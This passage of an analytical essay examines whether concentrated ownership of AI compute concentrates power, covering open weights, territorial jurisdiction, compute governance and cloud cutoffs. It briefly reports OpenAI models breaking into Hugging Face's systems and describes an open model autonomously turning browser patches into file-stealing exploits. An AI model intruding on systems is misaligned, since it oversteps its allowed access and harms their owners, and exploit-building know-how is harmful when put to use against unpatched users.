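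This case is extreme, but it shows how Amodei's claim that open weights shift the concentration could hold even with fifty competing owners. If owners can add chips quickly, the high rent attracts new capacity and customers eventually benefit. So how far open models spread economic power depends partly on how fast the industry can build, and chip supply currently limits that.

High rents are different from control. In a tight market with fifty owners, each earns a lot, but none can impose unusual terms on a customer willing to pay the going rate elsewhere. An owner with no rivals could both earn a lot and impose such terms.

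### Contestable markets and sunk costs

Alderson borrows from the theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol and other economists developed around 1980. According to the theory, even a monopolist may have to charge competitive prices if rivals can enter and leave freely. The standard example is an air route with a single airline. If the airline charges too much, a rival can fly a plane in, take some of the passengers, and move the plane to another route when fares fall. The airline knows this, so it keeps its fares low before any rival arrives.

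For this to work, entrants must be able to get their money back when they leave. Costs they can't recover are called sunk costs. Let $S$ be an entrant's sunk cost, $q$ the amount it expects to sell each month, and $T$ the number of months before the incumbent cuts its price to match. Entry pays only if the margin over running costs is greater than

$$\frac{S}{qT}$$

In theory, if entrants face no sunk costs, an incumbent can't charge more than its running costs without attracting a competitor. But training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, by Konwinski's estimate, and the money can't be recovered if the model finds no customers. If an entrant has to spend \$2 billion and expects to sell 100 million chip-hours of work a month for six months, the incumbent can charge about \$3.33 an hour above running costs without attracting the entrant. These figures are illustrative, but they show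 why Alderson says the theory fits frontier training badly.

The idea of a contestable market fits the hosting of open models much better than the development of frontier models. A host doesn't pay for training, can rent chips by the hour, and can stop when it likes. An open release therefore creates a contestable market in hosting, even though the market for frontier development isn't contestable. Owning data centers falls in between, because an owner can resell chips or find another tenant for them but can't move a building or its grid connection. Margins are likely to be thin for hosts and wider for frontier developers, while those of compute owners will probably depend on how scarce capacity is.

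### Who pays for open models

This argument depends on someone continuing to train good models and give them away. Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which push down the prices of established medicines and leave drug companies to earn their profits on newer ones. Companies that host open models, like makers of generics, depend on research that someone else has paid for.

Alderson thinks the supply of open models is becoming less reliable. Alibaba has released some models first, or only, through its own paid service, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 requires large commercial users to display the model's name, but DeepSeek has made its terms more permissive. If the best models stop being released, Alderson expects a handful of companies to capture much of the value that customers now enjoy. He would pay ten times today's prices himself, which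 gives some idea of how much those companies might charge without open competitors.

Chipmakers' self-interest may help keep open models available. Il Foglio reports that Nvidia has committed $26 billion to building its own open models. A company that earns its money from chips can afford to give models away, so the commercial motive that makes the letter look suspect also makes continued releases more likely. But the supply of open models would then depend on a company that sells the compute they run on.

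Nvidia has since moved into distribution as well. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, a leading site for downloading open models and one of the letter's original signatories, for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave the site open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). The owner of such a site could give more prominence to models that run best on its own chips, or make rival hardware less convenient to use. But it couldn't recall files already downloaded, and other sites could host copies. The purchase probably gives Nvidia more influence over which open models people find than over whether they can get them. The value of the promise to keep the site open will depend on whether anything besides Nvidia's own interest holds the company to it.

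### Models that their makers cannot withdraw

Besides making access cheaper, open weights protect users from losing it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay on the DeepLearning.AI website, Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 for everyone. The restriction was temporary, but a US government decision had cut off customers around the world. Noqta (2026) reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used the episode to argue for open weights, which users can run on their own systems, keep at a fixed version, and continue using regardless of government orders.

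Developers can also change a service on their own initiative. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for customers who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed it after criticism, but he objects that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face couldn't use closed models for its defence because of their restrictions, according to Il Foglio, and repaired the security gaps with open ones.

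Anthropic treats the same property as a danger, since a developer can't withdraw released weights from criminals either. The more important limit on how far open models spread power is that a company running one on rented chips still depends on the chips' owner and can lose access to them. Kahn reports that Britain began studying the harm it would suffer if it lost access to American models, and that its response includes a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a fund for AI of its own.

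### Several owners or one gatekeeper

Someone could grant all of these objections and still prefer many compute owners to a single gatekeeper. If eight owners each turned away one customer in five, and decided independently, a customer would have about one chance in 400,000 of being refused by all of them, compared with one in five under a single owner. This argument is serious because ownership of AI compute at the end of 2025 was about as concentrated as it would be with seven or eight equal owners.

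The weak point of this view is its assumption that the owners of compute act independently. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and one government order there could make most owners refuse the same customer. Owners might also refuse for the same commercial reason, such as wanting the chips for their own models. Having several owners protects customers well against one company's arbitrary decisions, but much less well when the owners share a government or a commercial interest.

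Konwinski, who opposes concentration, wants more than competition between companies. He proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute and public, philanthropic and corporate funding. He points out that the internet stayed open because particular people chose open protocols at critical moments. He concedes that even a well-funded commons won't match the budgets of the largest laboratories. It would give independent scientists a place to work, but with far less compute than those laboratories have.

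### How the view could prove wrong

High rental prices during a shortage are weak evidence about competition, because they would occur with any number of owners. The argument from competition would be seriously weakened if capacity caught up with demand and rental prices stayed far above costs for several years. Alderson's claim about switching would fail if closed developers raised their prices severalfold and kept most of their customers even for routine work.

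The argument from open weights would fail if developers stopped releasing models good enough to replace closed ones, or attached licences that stopped competing companies from hosting them. Evidence that Nvidia was using Hugging Face to disadvantage models built for other companies' chips would weaken it too. Having many compute owners would look like much poorer protection than it does now if several of them turned away the same lawful customer without a government order and the customer could not find another provider.

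The most damaging result for this view would be if competition made AI affordable for nearly everyone, as promised, without spreading power very far. Good open models might be free and compute cheap, with dozens of companies competing to host the models, while a handful of organisations still ran most of the world's AI labor because they could afford most of the chips.

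## The views that governments have the last word and that concentration aids oversight

People who accept that a few companies own most of the world's compute can still doubt that those companies will end up with the power. One reason is that every data center is in some country, whose government can overrule the owner. Another is that a small number of companies is easier for regulators to watch. People who make the second argument see concentration as useful for oversight, though some have also explained how it could go wrong.

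### Control through territory

A company can't move a data center across a border the way it can move money. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes facilities the size of several football fields, which cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and an allocation of electricity. The government that issues the permits also commands the police. It can refuse a site, cut off the power or send officers into the building, and the owner has no coercive power of its own.

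Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, make the clearest case that territory matters. They argue that states can regulate compute more easily when it is on their soil, because enforcing a law on machines abroad is difficult and other governments may contest it. A regulator could require a compliance check when a developer's data and algorithms arrive at a data center. This could help countries that have no other leverage over AI companies. The United States has jurisdiction over many of the developers, and the European Union over a market they want, but a smaller country may have jurisdiction only over the data centers on its territory.

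This claim is weaker than the claim that governments have the last word, and it applies to few governments. In October 2023 the same researchers checked where six leading cloud companies offered Nvidia's AI chips and found them in only 30 countries. They found the H100, then the best chip for training, only in the United States and the Netherlands. The census left out private data centers and Google's TPUs, so some countries may have more computing power than it suggests. But most governments probably have no large AI data center to control.

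ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Lehdonvirta has compared compute-supplying countries with oil producers, since both control access to a critical resource. The comparison overstates the host country's power, because chips become outdated much faster than oil fields run dry. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a country that seized data centers with 10% of it and could buy no more chips would hold 3.8% after a year and 1.5% after two. Seizing the machines might still be worthwhile in an emergency, but a government that wants lasting AI capacity needs companies it may not control to keep cooperating.

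### Territory, owner and chip supplier

More than one government can claim authority over the same data center. International law recognises a state's jurisdiction over what happens in its territory and over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. *人工智能计算主权* (*AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) therefore separates three levels of "compute sovereignty": how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

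Britain hosts significant computing capacity, but overseas companies own or control much of it, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. Britain also has almost no AI chip supply of its own. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic of the Oxford findings, shows only the United States and China with AI chips from domestic suppliers.

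Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center full of Nvidia chips near London. The British government can close it or set conditions on its operation. The American government can order the cloud company to turn away a customer there, and it can also stop Nvidia from selling replacement chips. Britain therefore has the most direct power to shut the data center down, but little power to make anyone keep it running or up to date. A country that worries about losing access to AI needs the power to keep data centers running more than the power to close them.

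The owner's nationality matters a great deal outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects in other countries. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for computing capacity. Another 36% of the investment was in projects whose operator they could not identify, so American companies accounted for three quarters of the investment with a known operator. The data came from public reports up to autumn 2024 and probably undercount Chinese projects, so these shares are approximate.

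Richardson and colleagues point out that control of a data center depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements as well as a legal claim. Both the United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data stored abroad, but that is a much narrower power than deciding who may use the chips. If the host country and the owner's home country gave opposite orders, the company would probably choose between them by weighing what it had at stake in each country, and most of the largest owners have far more at stake in the United States.

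Many governments are trying to close the gap between hosting compute and controlling it. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) tracks more than 170 national AI projects. Over three fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company, so roughly half of all the projects rely on American firms. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April 2026, a modest move towards independence. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is stricter. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes its four tiers, which require different degrees of European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. Governments can also buy "sovereign" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often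 rearrange a country's dependence rather than end it.

The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) in Cambridge raises a more basic objection, that states are paying for AI infrastructure while giving up the capacity to govern it. A government that can't audit the algorithms running its energy grid, or contest the terms on which a company handles its health data, gains little authority from having the servers within its borders. Closing a data center is also a crude threat if hospitals and banks depend on it, because closing it would hurt the government's own citizens. The territorial argument is strongest for the United States, which has the sites, the owners and the chip designers, and second strongest for China. In nearly every other country, a foreign government may have the last word.

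### Why compute is easier to govern than other inputs

A government that can command a data center still has to know when to do so. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of compute make this easier than it is with AI's other inputs. The first is detectability. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and large data centers are visible in satellite images. But an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and an image of a building doesn't show which models run in it.

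Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. But anyone can copy data or an algorithm once it has been published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Quantifiability means that officials can count chips and work out what they are capable of. If $N$ chips have a peak rate of $r$ operations a second and run for $t$ seconds at a fraction $u$ of that rate, they perform

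$$\text{operations} = N \times r \times u \times t$$

The 2023 US executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for training a model. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves 30% of that peak. At that rate, the cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about 195 days to reach the threshold. Even at the full peak rate, which nobody achieves, it would need 58 days. A regulator who knew only that a customer had rented the whole cluster for a month could therefore rule out a training run of that size.

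Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. Besides TSMC's hold on manufacturing, a single company makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips' finest features, so a regulator would need to start counting chips at only a few places. Ownership is concentrated too. By the rough estimates for the end of 2025, rules that bound seven owners would have reached about 78% of the world's AI compute. Such rules could also leave ordinary computing unaffected, since AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and a tiny fraction of all chips.

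These properties help regulators much less with small-scale use. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model may need only a few chips, which regulators are unlikely to notice. This is a serious gap for anyone worried mainly about misuse, but it matters less for power concentration, which depends on running AI at a scale that is hard to hide.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments work through the companies that provide compute, much as they use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers. These companies would protect models from theft, keep basic records of who used how much compute, verify customers' identities and activities, and enforce rules by limiting or cutting off access.

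In practice, a cloud company would first check the identity of anyone who wanted a very large amount of compute. Heim and colleagues think the company could use the billing and basic technical data it already collects to estimate how much compute a job used and whether the job was training or inference, without reading the customer's code. It would report jobs above a threshold to the government, and it would refuse or stop a job if the developer lacked a required licence.

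The method can't currently show what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test unless the cloud company inspects the customer's code and data. It also needs international agreement, because customers could move to countries with laxer rules. Without an agreement, American operators abroad might partly compensate, because the US government can regulate chips already installed overseas through them, while export controls mostly affect new sales.

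A harder problem is that some cloud companies also develop AI. Google would be checking Google DeepMind, and Microsoft could be reporting on OpenAI, a customer it has invested billions in. Heim and colleagues want the rules to also cover a company's internal use. That is necessary, but the government can't rely on the cloud company as an independent check, so it needs its own inspectors for the largest users.

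Governments have so far adopted only part of this. Under the 2023 order, the US government moved to require cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rule on customer checks. The EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier models both use training compute to decide which models face stricter rules, but they place the duties on developers rather than cloud companies.

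### Who controls the controls

The main objection to compute governance is that the means of restraining a dangerous developer would work equally well against a political opponent or a commercial rival. Sastry and colleagues raise this objection themselves, calling compute governance "a double-edged sword" that can also "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". A large company might persuade officials to write rules that its smaller competitors can't meet. In early 2024 they saw no sign that compute providers were using their position for political ends, but thought this could change.

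The danger depends on how a scheme divides authority. The paper's most drastic proposal is multiparty control, under which chips would start a very large job only after several parties had each signed it cryptographically. This stops any one party from acting alone but gives each a veto. If eight cloud companies all had to approve every project and each independently refused one in five, only about 17% would go ahead.

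Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards. Regulators should exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, use methods that protect privacy, and reserve controls on compute for harms so large that punishment afterwards would come too late. They should review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. The law should also limit what regulators can demand, and it should provide for judicial review, internal inspectors, whistleblower protections and public reports.

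The first two safeguards address the worry about privacy fairly well, since a rule that applies only to jobs costing many millions of dollars doesn't affect ordinary people's computers. They do much less to address the worry about power, because anyone who wanted to dominate AI would care about the large clusters that remain under control. The third and fourth rely on the judgment of the same officials whose trustworthiness is in question. Only the legal safeguards constrain those officials directly, and they work only while courts and legislatures can make a government obey, so the safeguards are a reasonable answer to gradual overreach in a working democracy but a weak one to a government that ignores its courts. They also offer little protection to foreigners, who may depend on the same compute but can't vote and may have no standing to sue.

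One argument for the scheme is that cloud companies can already cut customers off, often under terms they wrote themselves. A law that specified when they must do so, and gave the customer an appeal, could leave that customer better protected. The paper also discusses chips that a regulator could disable remotely, an idea that Sastry and colleagues call highly speculative. The same argument doesn't apply to these chips, because they would carry a new means of control wherever they went. Britain could own a data center on British soil that a foreign government could turn off.

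Much therefore depends on whether the courts can stop a cut-off order. A government might order a cloud company to drop a lawful but politically inconvenient customer. If a court overturned the order and the customer got its compute back, that would be good evidence that the safeguards work. If the company complied and the customer had nowhere to appeal, concentrated ownership would have made the abuse easier, because the government would have needed to call only a handful of companies.

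## What model weights are worth without compute

A copied model does nothing until someone runs it. How much power it gives its new holder depends on how many chips each running copy needs and how many copies the holder needs to run. Kimi K3, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, is a good test case because it is among the most capable open-weight models of 2026 and several companies have published what they needed to run it.

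### One working copy of Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, and stores most of them in 4 bits each. If all of them were stored that way, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. Some parts need more precision, and the full download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026).

A file of that size fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires enough high-bandwidth memory on AI chips to hold the whole file. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word), which cuts the arithmetic by more than 95%. The other parameters must still be kept in memory because the next token may need them.

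vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for serving models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips as the easiest setup. Eight B300s together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and the text it is working on. Older chips have less memory, so running K3 takes more of them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s, which the guide doesn't list, and had it answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software.

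Hyperstack's setup cost \$64 an hour. Spheron, a broker of chip rentals, lists its cheapest option at \$46.72 an hour. Running one copy all year would cost roughly \$410,000 to \$560,000, which a university or a medium-sized company could afford. Someone who needs K3 for an afternoon can rent the same chips for a few hundred dollars.

### How much work each chip can do

One copy of a model can serve many users at once, and running it for only one is very wasteful. A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads all of the input together, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chips can calculate. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the weights and the stored context from memory, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model writes. But the chips can fetch the weights once and use them for every user they are serving at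 that moment.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast chips can run Kimi K2.6, K3's smaller predecessor, using a performance model adjusted to match 111 real test runs of the closely related K2.5. By these estimates, a rack of 72 GB200 chips produces about 400,000 tokens a second when it serves many short requests together. A lone user would get a few hundred tokens a second at most, because each step has a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, and more than 99% of the rack's capacity would sit idle. Someone with a copied model and little work for it can't fill the rack the way a cloud company with thousands of customers can, so each answer costs them far more. This may be partly why Moonshot, according to Yotta Labs, recommends at least 64 chips for production use.

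Chips generate output more slowly when inputs are longer. Epoch's model covers 3.4 million Blackwell chips, and its totals work out to about 5,900 output tokens a second per chip for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 1,800 with 25,000, and 150 with 128,000. K3 uses just over three times as many parameters per token as K2.6, and dividing by that ratio gives rough figures for K3 of 1,800, 540 and 45. The last figure is probably too low for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. SemiAnalysis points out that agents reuse most of their context from one step to the next, but Epoch's model treats every request as new.

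The importance of memory also explains why the world's inference capacity, as measured by Epoch's Inference Performance Index, grew so much faster than its peak compute in the year to mid-2026. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the index assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new ones per request. Such work requires fetching a lot of data from memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have more and faster memory than their predecessors, and better links to one another. They can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which take half as long to fetch as 8-bit ones, but a count of 8-bit operations doesn't reflect that gain.

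The gap between the two measures may not keep widening so fast. Epoch's index rises eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200.

### From chips to agents

With an estimate of tokens per chip, it is easy to work out how many agents an organisation could run at once:

$$\text{simultaneous agents} = \frac{\text{chips} \times \text{tokens per second per chip} \times \text{utilization}}{\text{tokens per second per agent}}$$

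Utilization is the share of the chips' capacity that does useful work, and 50% is a reasonable assumption. Epoch assumes that 35 tokens a second is the slowest speed users find acceptable, and cites evidence that coding agents' requests average around 25,000 input tokens. Running K3 at 540 tokens a second, each Blackwell chip could then support 540 × 0.5 ÷ 35, or about 7.7 agents at once.

The table applies this to four cases. The university's 256 chips and the state's 20,000 are assumptions. The hyperscaler's 5 million H100e is the amount Google owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which Anthropic uses, has roughly 700,000 H100e. Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.4 H100e.

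| Who runs K3 | Blackwell chips or equivalent | Agents, 25,000 tokens of input | Agents, 128,000 tokens of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster | 256 | 2,000 | 160 |
| Mid-sized state | 20,000 | 150,000 | 13,000 |
| New Carlisle data center | 300,000 | 2.3 million | 190,000 |
| Hyperscaler, whole fleet | 2.1 million | 16 million | 1.4 million |

These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* made a similar estimate earlier and got about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The ratios are much more reliable because, with the same model on similar chips, they depend only on the number of chips. The hyperscaler can run about 8,000 times as many agents as the university even if the totals are wrong.

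Catching up would be very expensive. A million K3 agents would need about 130,000 Blackwell chips. If Spheron's price is for eight B300s, renting all 130,000 chips would cost around \$6.6 billion a year, though a customer of that size would get a discount.

### When one copy is enough

For some purposes, a university's cluster is as good as a hyperscaler's. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (November 2026) described a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches their users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw it repairs. Working alone in an offline test environment, GLM 5.3 did this for six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. It built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Each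 success cost about \$1,000. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

Model weights are valuable even without many chips when a result has to be found only once. Whoever finds a software flaw can use it against any number of unpatched computers, so running a second million copies of the model would add little. The same goes for a weapon design or a mathematical proof. Compute is hardly an obstacle to such work, and access to good weights matters much more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability by only six to seven months.

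Extra compute helps somewhat. An attacker with more of it can search a thousand programs at once, and a defender with more of it can test and distribute fixes sooner. But a small group can still do serious damage with one copy of the model.

### When the job needs millions

Labor is different because each hour of work can be used only once. An agent handling one customer's accounts can't use the same tokens for another's.

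Suppose the mid-sized state has 50 million people, 25 million of them workers. Its 150,000 agents could run 168 hours a week, so they would work as many hours as about 650,000 people on 40-hour weeks. That would equal 2.6% of the workforce if K3 could do every job as well as a person, which it can't. The hyperscaler's 16 million agents would work as many hours as 68 million people. That is about half the number of full-time workers in the United States in 2024, which *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems the world could run, puts at 135 million. Downloading K3 does almost nothing to close the gap between the state and the hyperscaler. This supports at least the AI-workforce argument's claim that compute limits the number of copies.

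A state could run more agents on its chips by using smaller models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide, assuming they run on models that need little compute. This helps with work that such models can do, but it doesn't change the state's share of the total, since the hyperscaler can use the same models.

A shortage of compute would prevent the most intensive surveillance, but a government that already had access to people's messages could still screen them daily. Suppose the state wants K3 to read 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words) of each person's messages every day and write a 1,000-token assessment. At 50% utilization, one chip could do this for about 23,000 people a day, so covering the whole population would take about 2,100 chips, a tenth of what the state has. Giving every citizen a dedicated agent would take about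 6.5 million chips, three times the hyperscaler's fleet.

### Ord's argument about inference

The formula treats the number of tokens a task needs as fixed, but developers increasingly get better results by letting a model work for longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on risks from AI, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect on the value of weights depends on where the extra inference takes place.

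If inference scaling takes place at deployment, when customers use the model, Ord expects both open-weight models and the security of closed weights to become somewhat less important. If the hardest tasks came to need 100 times as many tokens, the university's 2,000 agents would do only as much of that work as 20 could before, and anyone who stole the weights would need the same extra compute. Ord also thinks this would reduce the impact of the first human-level models, presumably because few people could afford to run many of them.

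Ord's other case is inference inside the laboratory, as part of training. A developer could let a model use a lot of compute on each problem, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Ord finds its effects harder to predict, and thinks they could range from a revival of ordinary scaling to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

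A copy could be worth much more in this second case. The laboratory would already have paid for the long computation, and anyone who got the weights would benefit from it for the price of a few chips. But a laboratory that improved its models this way might have good reason not to release them.

Developers seem to be expanding both kinds of inference. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This inference supports research, though it is not quite the training loop Ord describes. His first case is therefore a good reason to expect chips to matter more at deployment, but it gives only weak grounds for worrying less about theft of model weights.

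### How scarce inference is

Moonshot itself ran short of chips and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of unveiling K3, before it had released the weights. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports the company's explanation that demand had come close to the limits of its GPU capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that serving K3 to millions of monthly users would probably take billions of dollars in chips and energy.

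DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had the same problem in February 2025, when it stopped letting customers add credit to their accounts because it lacked server capacity (Reuters, *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups*, 2025). Both companies had suddenly become famous, and US export controls restrict the chips they can buy, so their shortages are weak evidence about the world as a whole. But they do show that a developer can have one of the best models available and still be unable to serve everyone who wants to pay for it.

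Releasing K3's weights gave Moonshot a way around the problem, because American and European clouds can offer the model to far more people than Moonshot's own machines can. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that an open release can turn other companies' computing power into an advantage for the developer. But the clouds collect the hosting revenue, and largely for this reason *Open Weights, Many Winners*, from the investors' newsletter Aspiring for Intelligence, names compute as the short-term winner from open models. It also reports that Z.ai is building a one-gigawatt data center to serve its GLM models, which suggests that Z.ai doesn't think weights are enough.

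Rental prices are a broader measure of scarcity than one company's subscriptions. Hyperstack's price for K3 works out to \$2 an hour per H100, a chip whose memory is two Nvidia generations behind the B300's. Such an old chip would be hard to rent out if newer ones were plentiful and cheap, but one price from July can't establish a trend. A sustained rise in rents for old chips would be much better evidence of a shortage, because hardware normally loses value as it ages.

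Epoch estimates that if all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 had served K2.6, they could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests. It puts demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. It also estimates that supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. With the highest supply figure and the lowest demand figure, demand would take more than four years to catch up with supply. With the lowest supply and the highest demand, demand was already eight times supply.

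The growth rate for demand is also uncertain. It comes from counts of all the tokens that Google and other providers process, many of which may come from small models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes analyses of this kind as informal. Still, a shortage is most likely in the long-context work that agents do. If one occurs, Epoch AI expects the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. It notes that Anthropic has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours.

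### What should raise or lower the estimate

The findings on labor should raise estimates of how much AI will concentrate economic power. Even if every developer published its best weights, the hyperscaler could still run thousands of times as many agents as the university. Evidence that hard tasks need ever more tokens should raise those estimates further, and so should a rise in compute rental prices that lasted after new data centers opened.

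The Firefox result should lower estimates of how completely compute owners could control dangerous capabilities, since an attacker needs so little hardware. This is hardly good news, but it is evidence against concentrated power. The monitoring arithmetic makes it less likely that a few compute owners would monopolize mass surveillance, but more likely that many governments could each use a copied model to tighten their hold on their own citizens.

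## How far renters depend on compute owners

Anyone who wants to run a copied model for millions of people needs chips, and most organisations rent them. An owner can end a renter's service, or weaken the renter more quietly by raising prices or serving other customers first. Cloud companies have cut off several well-known customers since 2010, but there is no well-documented case of a compute owner doing this to a leading AI developer.

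### Six cutoffs

The disputes that produced the best evidence were about web hosting, email and business software. Only the Israeli case involved AI services.

| Customer | Who decided, and under what pressure | What the customer lost | How it recovered | What a court did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon, after a senator's staff contacted it | Web hosting | Moved to a Swedish host within about a day | No case |
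| Parler, 2021 | Amazon, with no known government order | Web hosting | Returned on another host after about five weeks | Refused to make Amazon restore service |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Microsoft and Amazon, after US sanctions | Email; Amazon also gave notice | Went bankrupt within weeks | Ordered Microsoft to give the trustees data |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Software and access to its own data | Got service back within days | Closed the case once service was back |
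| Israel's Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft, after press reports and staff protests | Some cloud storage and AI services | Reportedly moved its data beforehand | No case |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 (disputed) | Unclear; followed US sanctions | The prosecutor's email | Prosecutor changed email provider | No ruling |

In 2010, WikiLeaks moved its site to Amazon's servers while it was publishing leaked American diplomatic cables. Staff working for Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about it. Amazon removed the site the next day, though no law required it to. It denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material it had no rights to.

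Sanctions put providers under much more pressure, but a provider still has to work out what the sanctions require. After the United States sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank over its Russian ownership, Microsoft cut off the bank's email and Amazon gave notice of a similar move, according to Global Trade Review's *Solvent but bankrupt*. A court declared the bank bankrupt on 22 April 2022, although it was solvent. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, the trustees argued that Microsoft could have kept serving the bank for another month. The cutoff was probably only part of the cause, since the Dutch insolvency scholar Wessels attributes the bankruptcy to the sanctions themselves, which left the bank unable to trade.

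Microsoft also seems to have gone further than it had to with Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services later that month. *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (The Week, 2025) reports Nayara's complaint that it lost access to its own data despite having fully paid for its licences. Nayara runs about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, so a long suspension could have affected far more people than its own staff. Microsoft restored the services within days (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). The EU sanctions were still in force, so they probably hadn't required a complete suspension.

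Providers have also cut off services when no sanctions required it. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services in September. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

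The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, though it acknowledged "the disconnection of the sanctioned official". It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative, so a provider can lose a customer even when it disputes having cut off service.

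### What the courts could do

Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, got the clearest ruling on a purely commercial cutoff. It had 15 million accounts, and Amazon had warned it several times about its users' posts, according to Goldman's *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*. Amazon stopped hosting Parler a few days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Parler sued for breach of contract and antitrust violations, claiming that Amazon wanted to favour Twitter.

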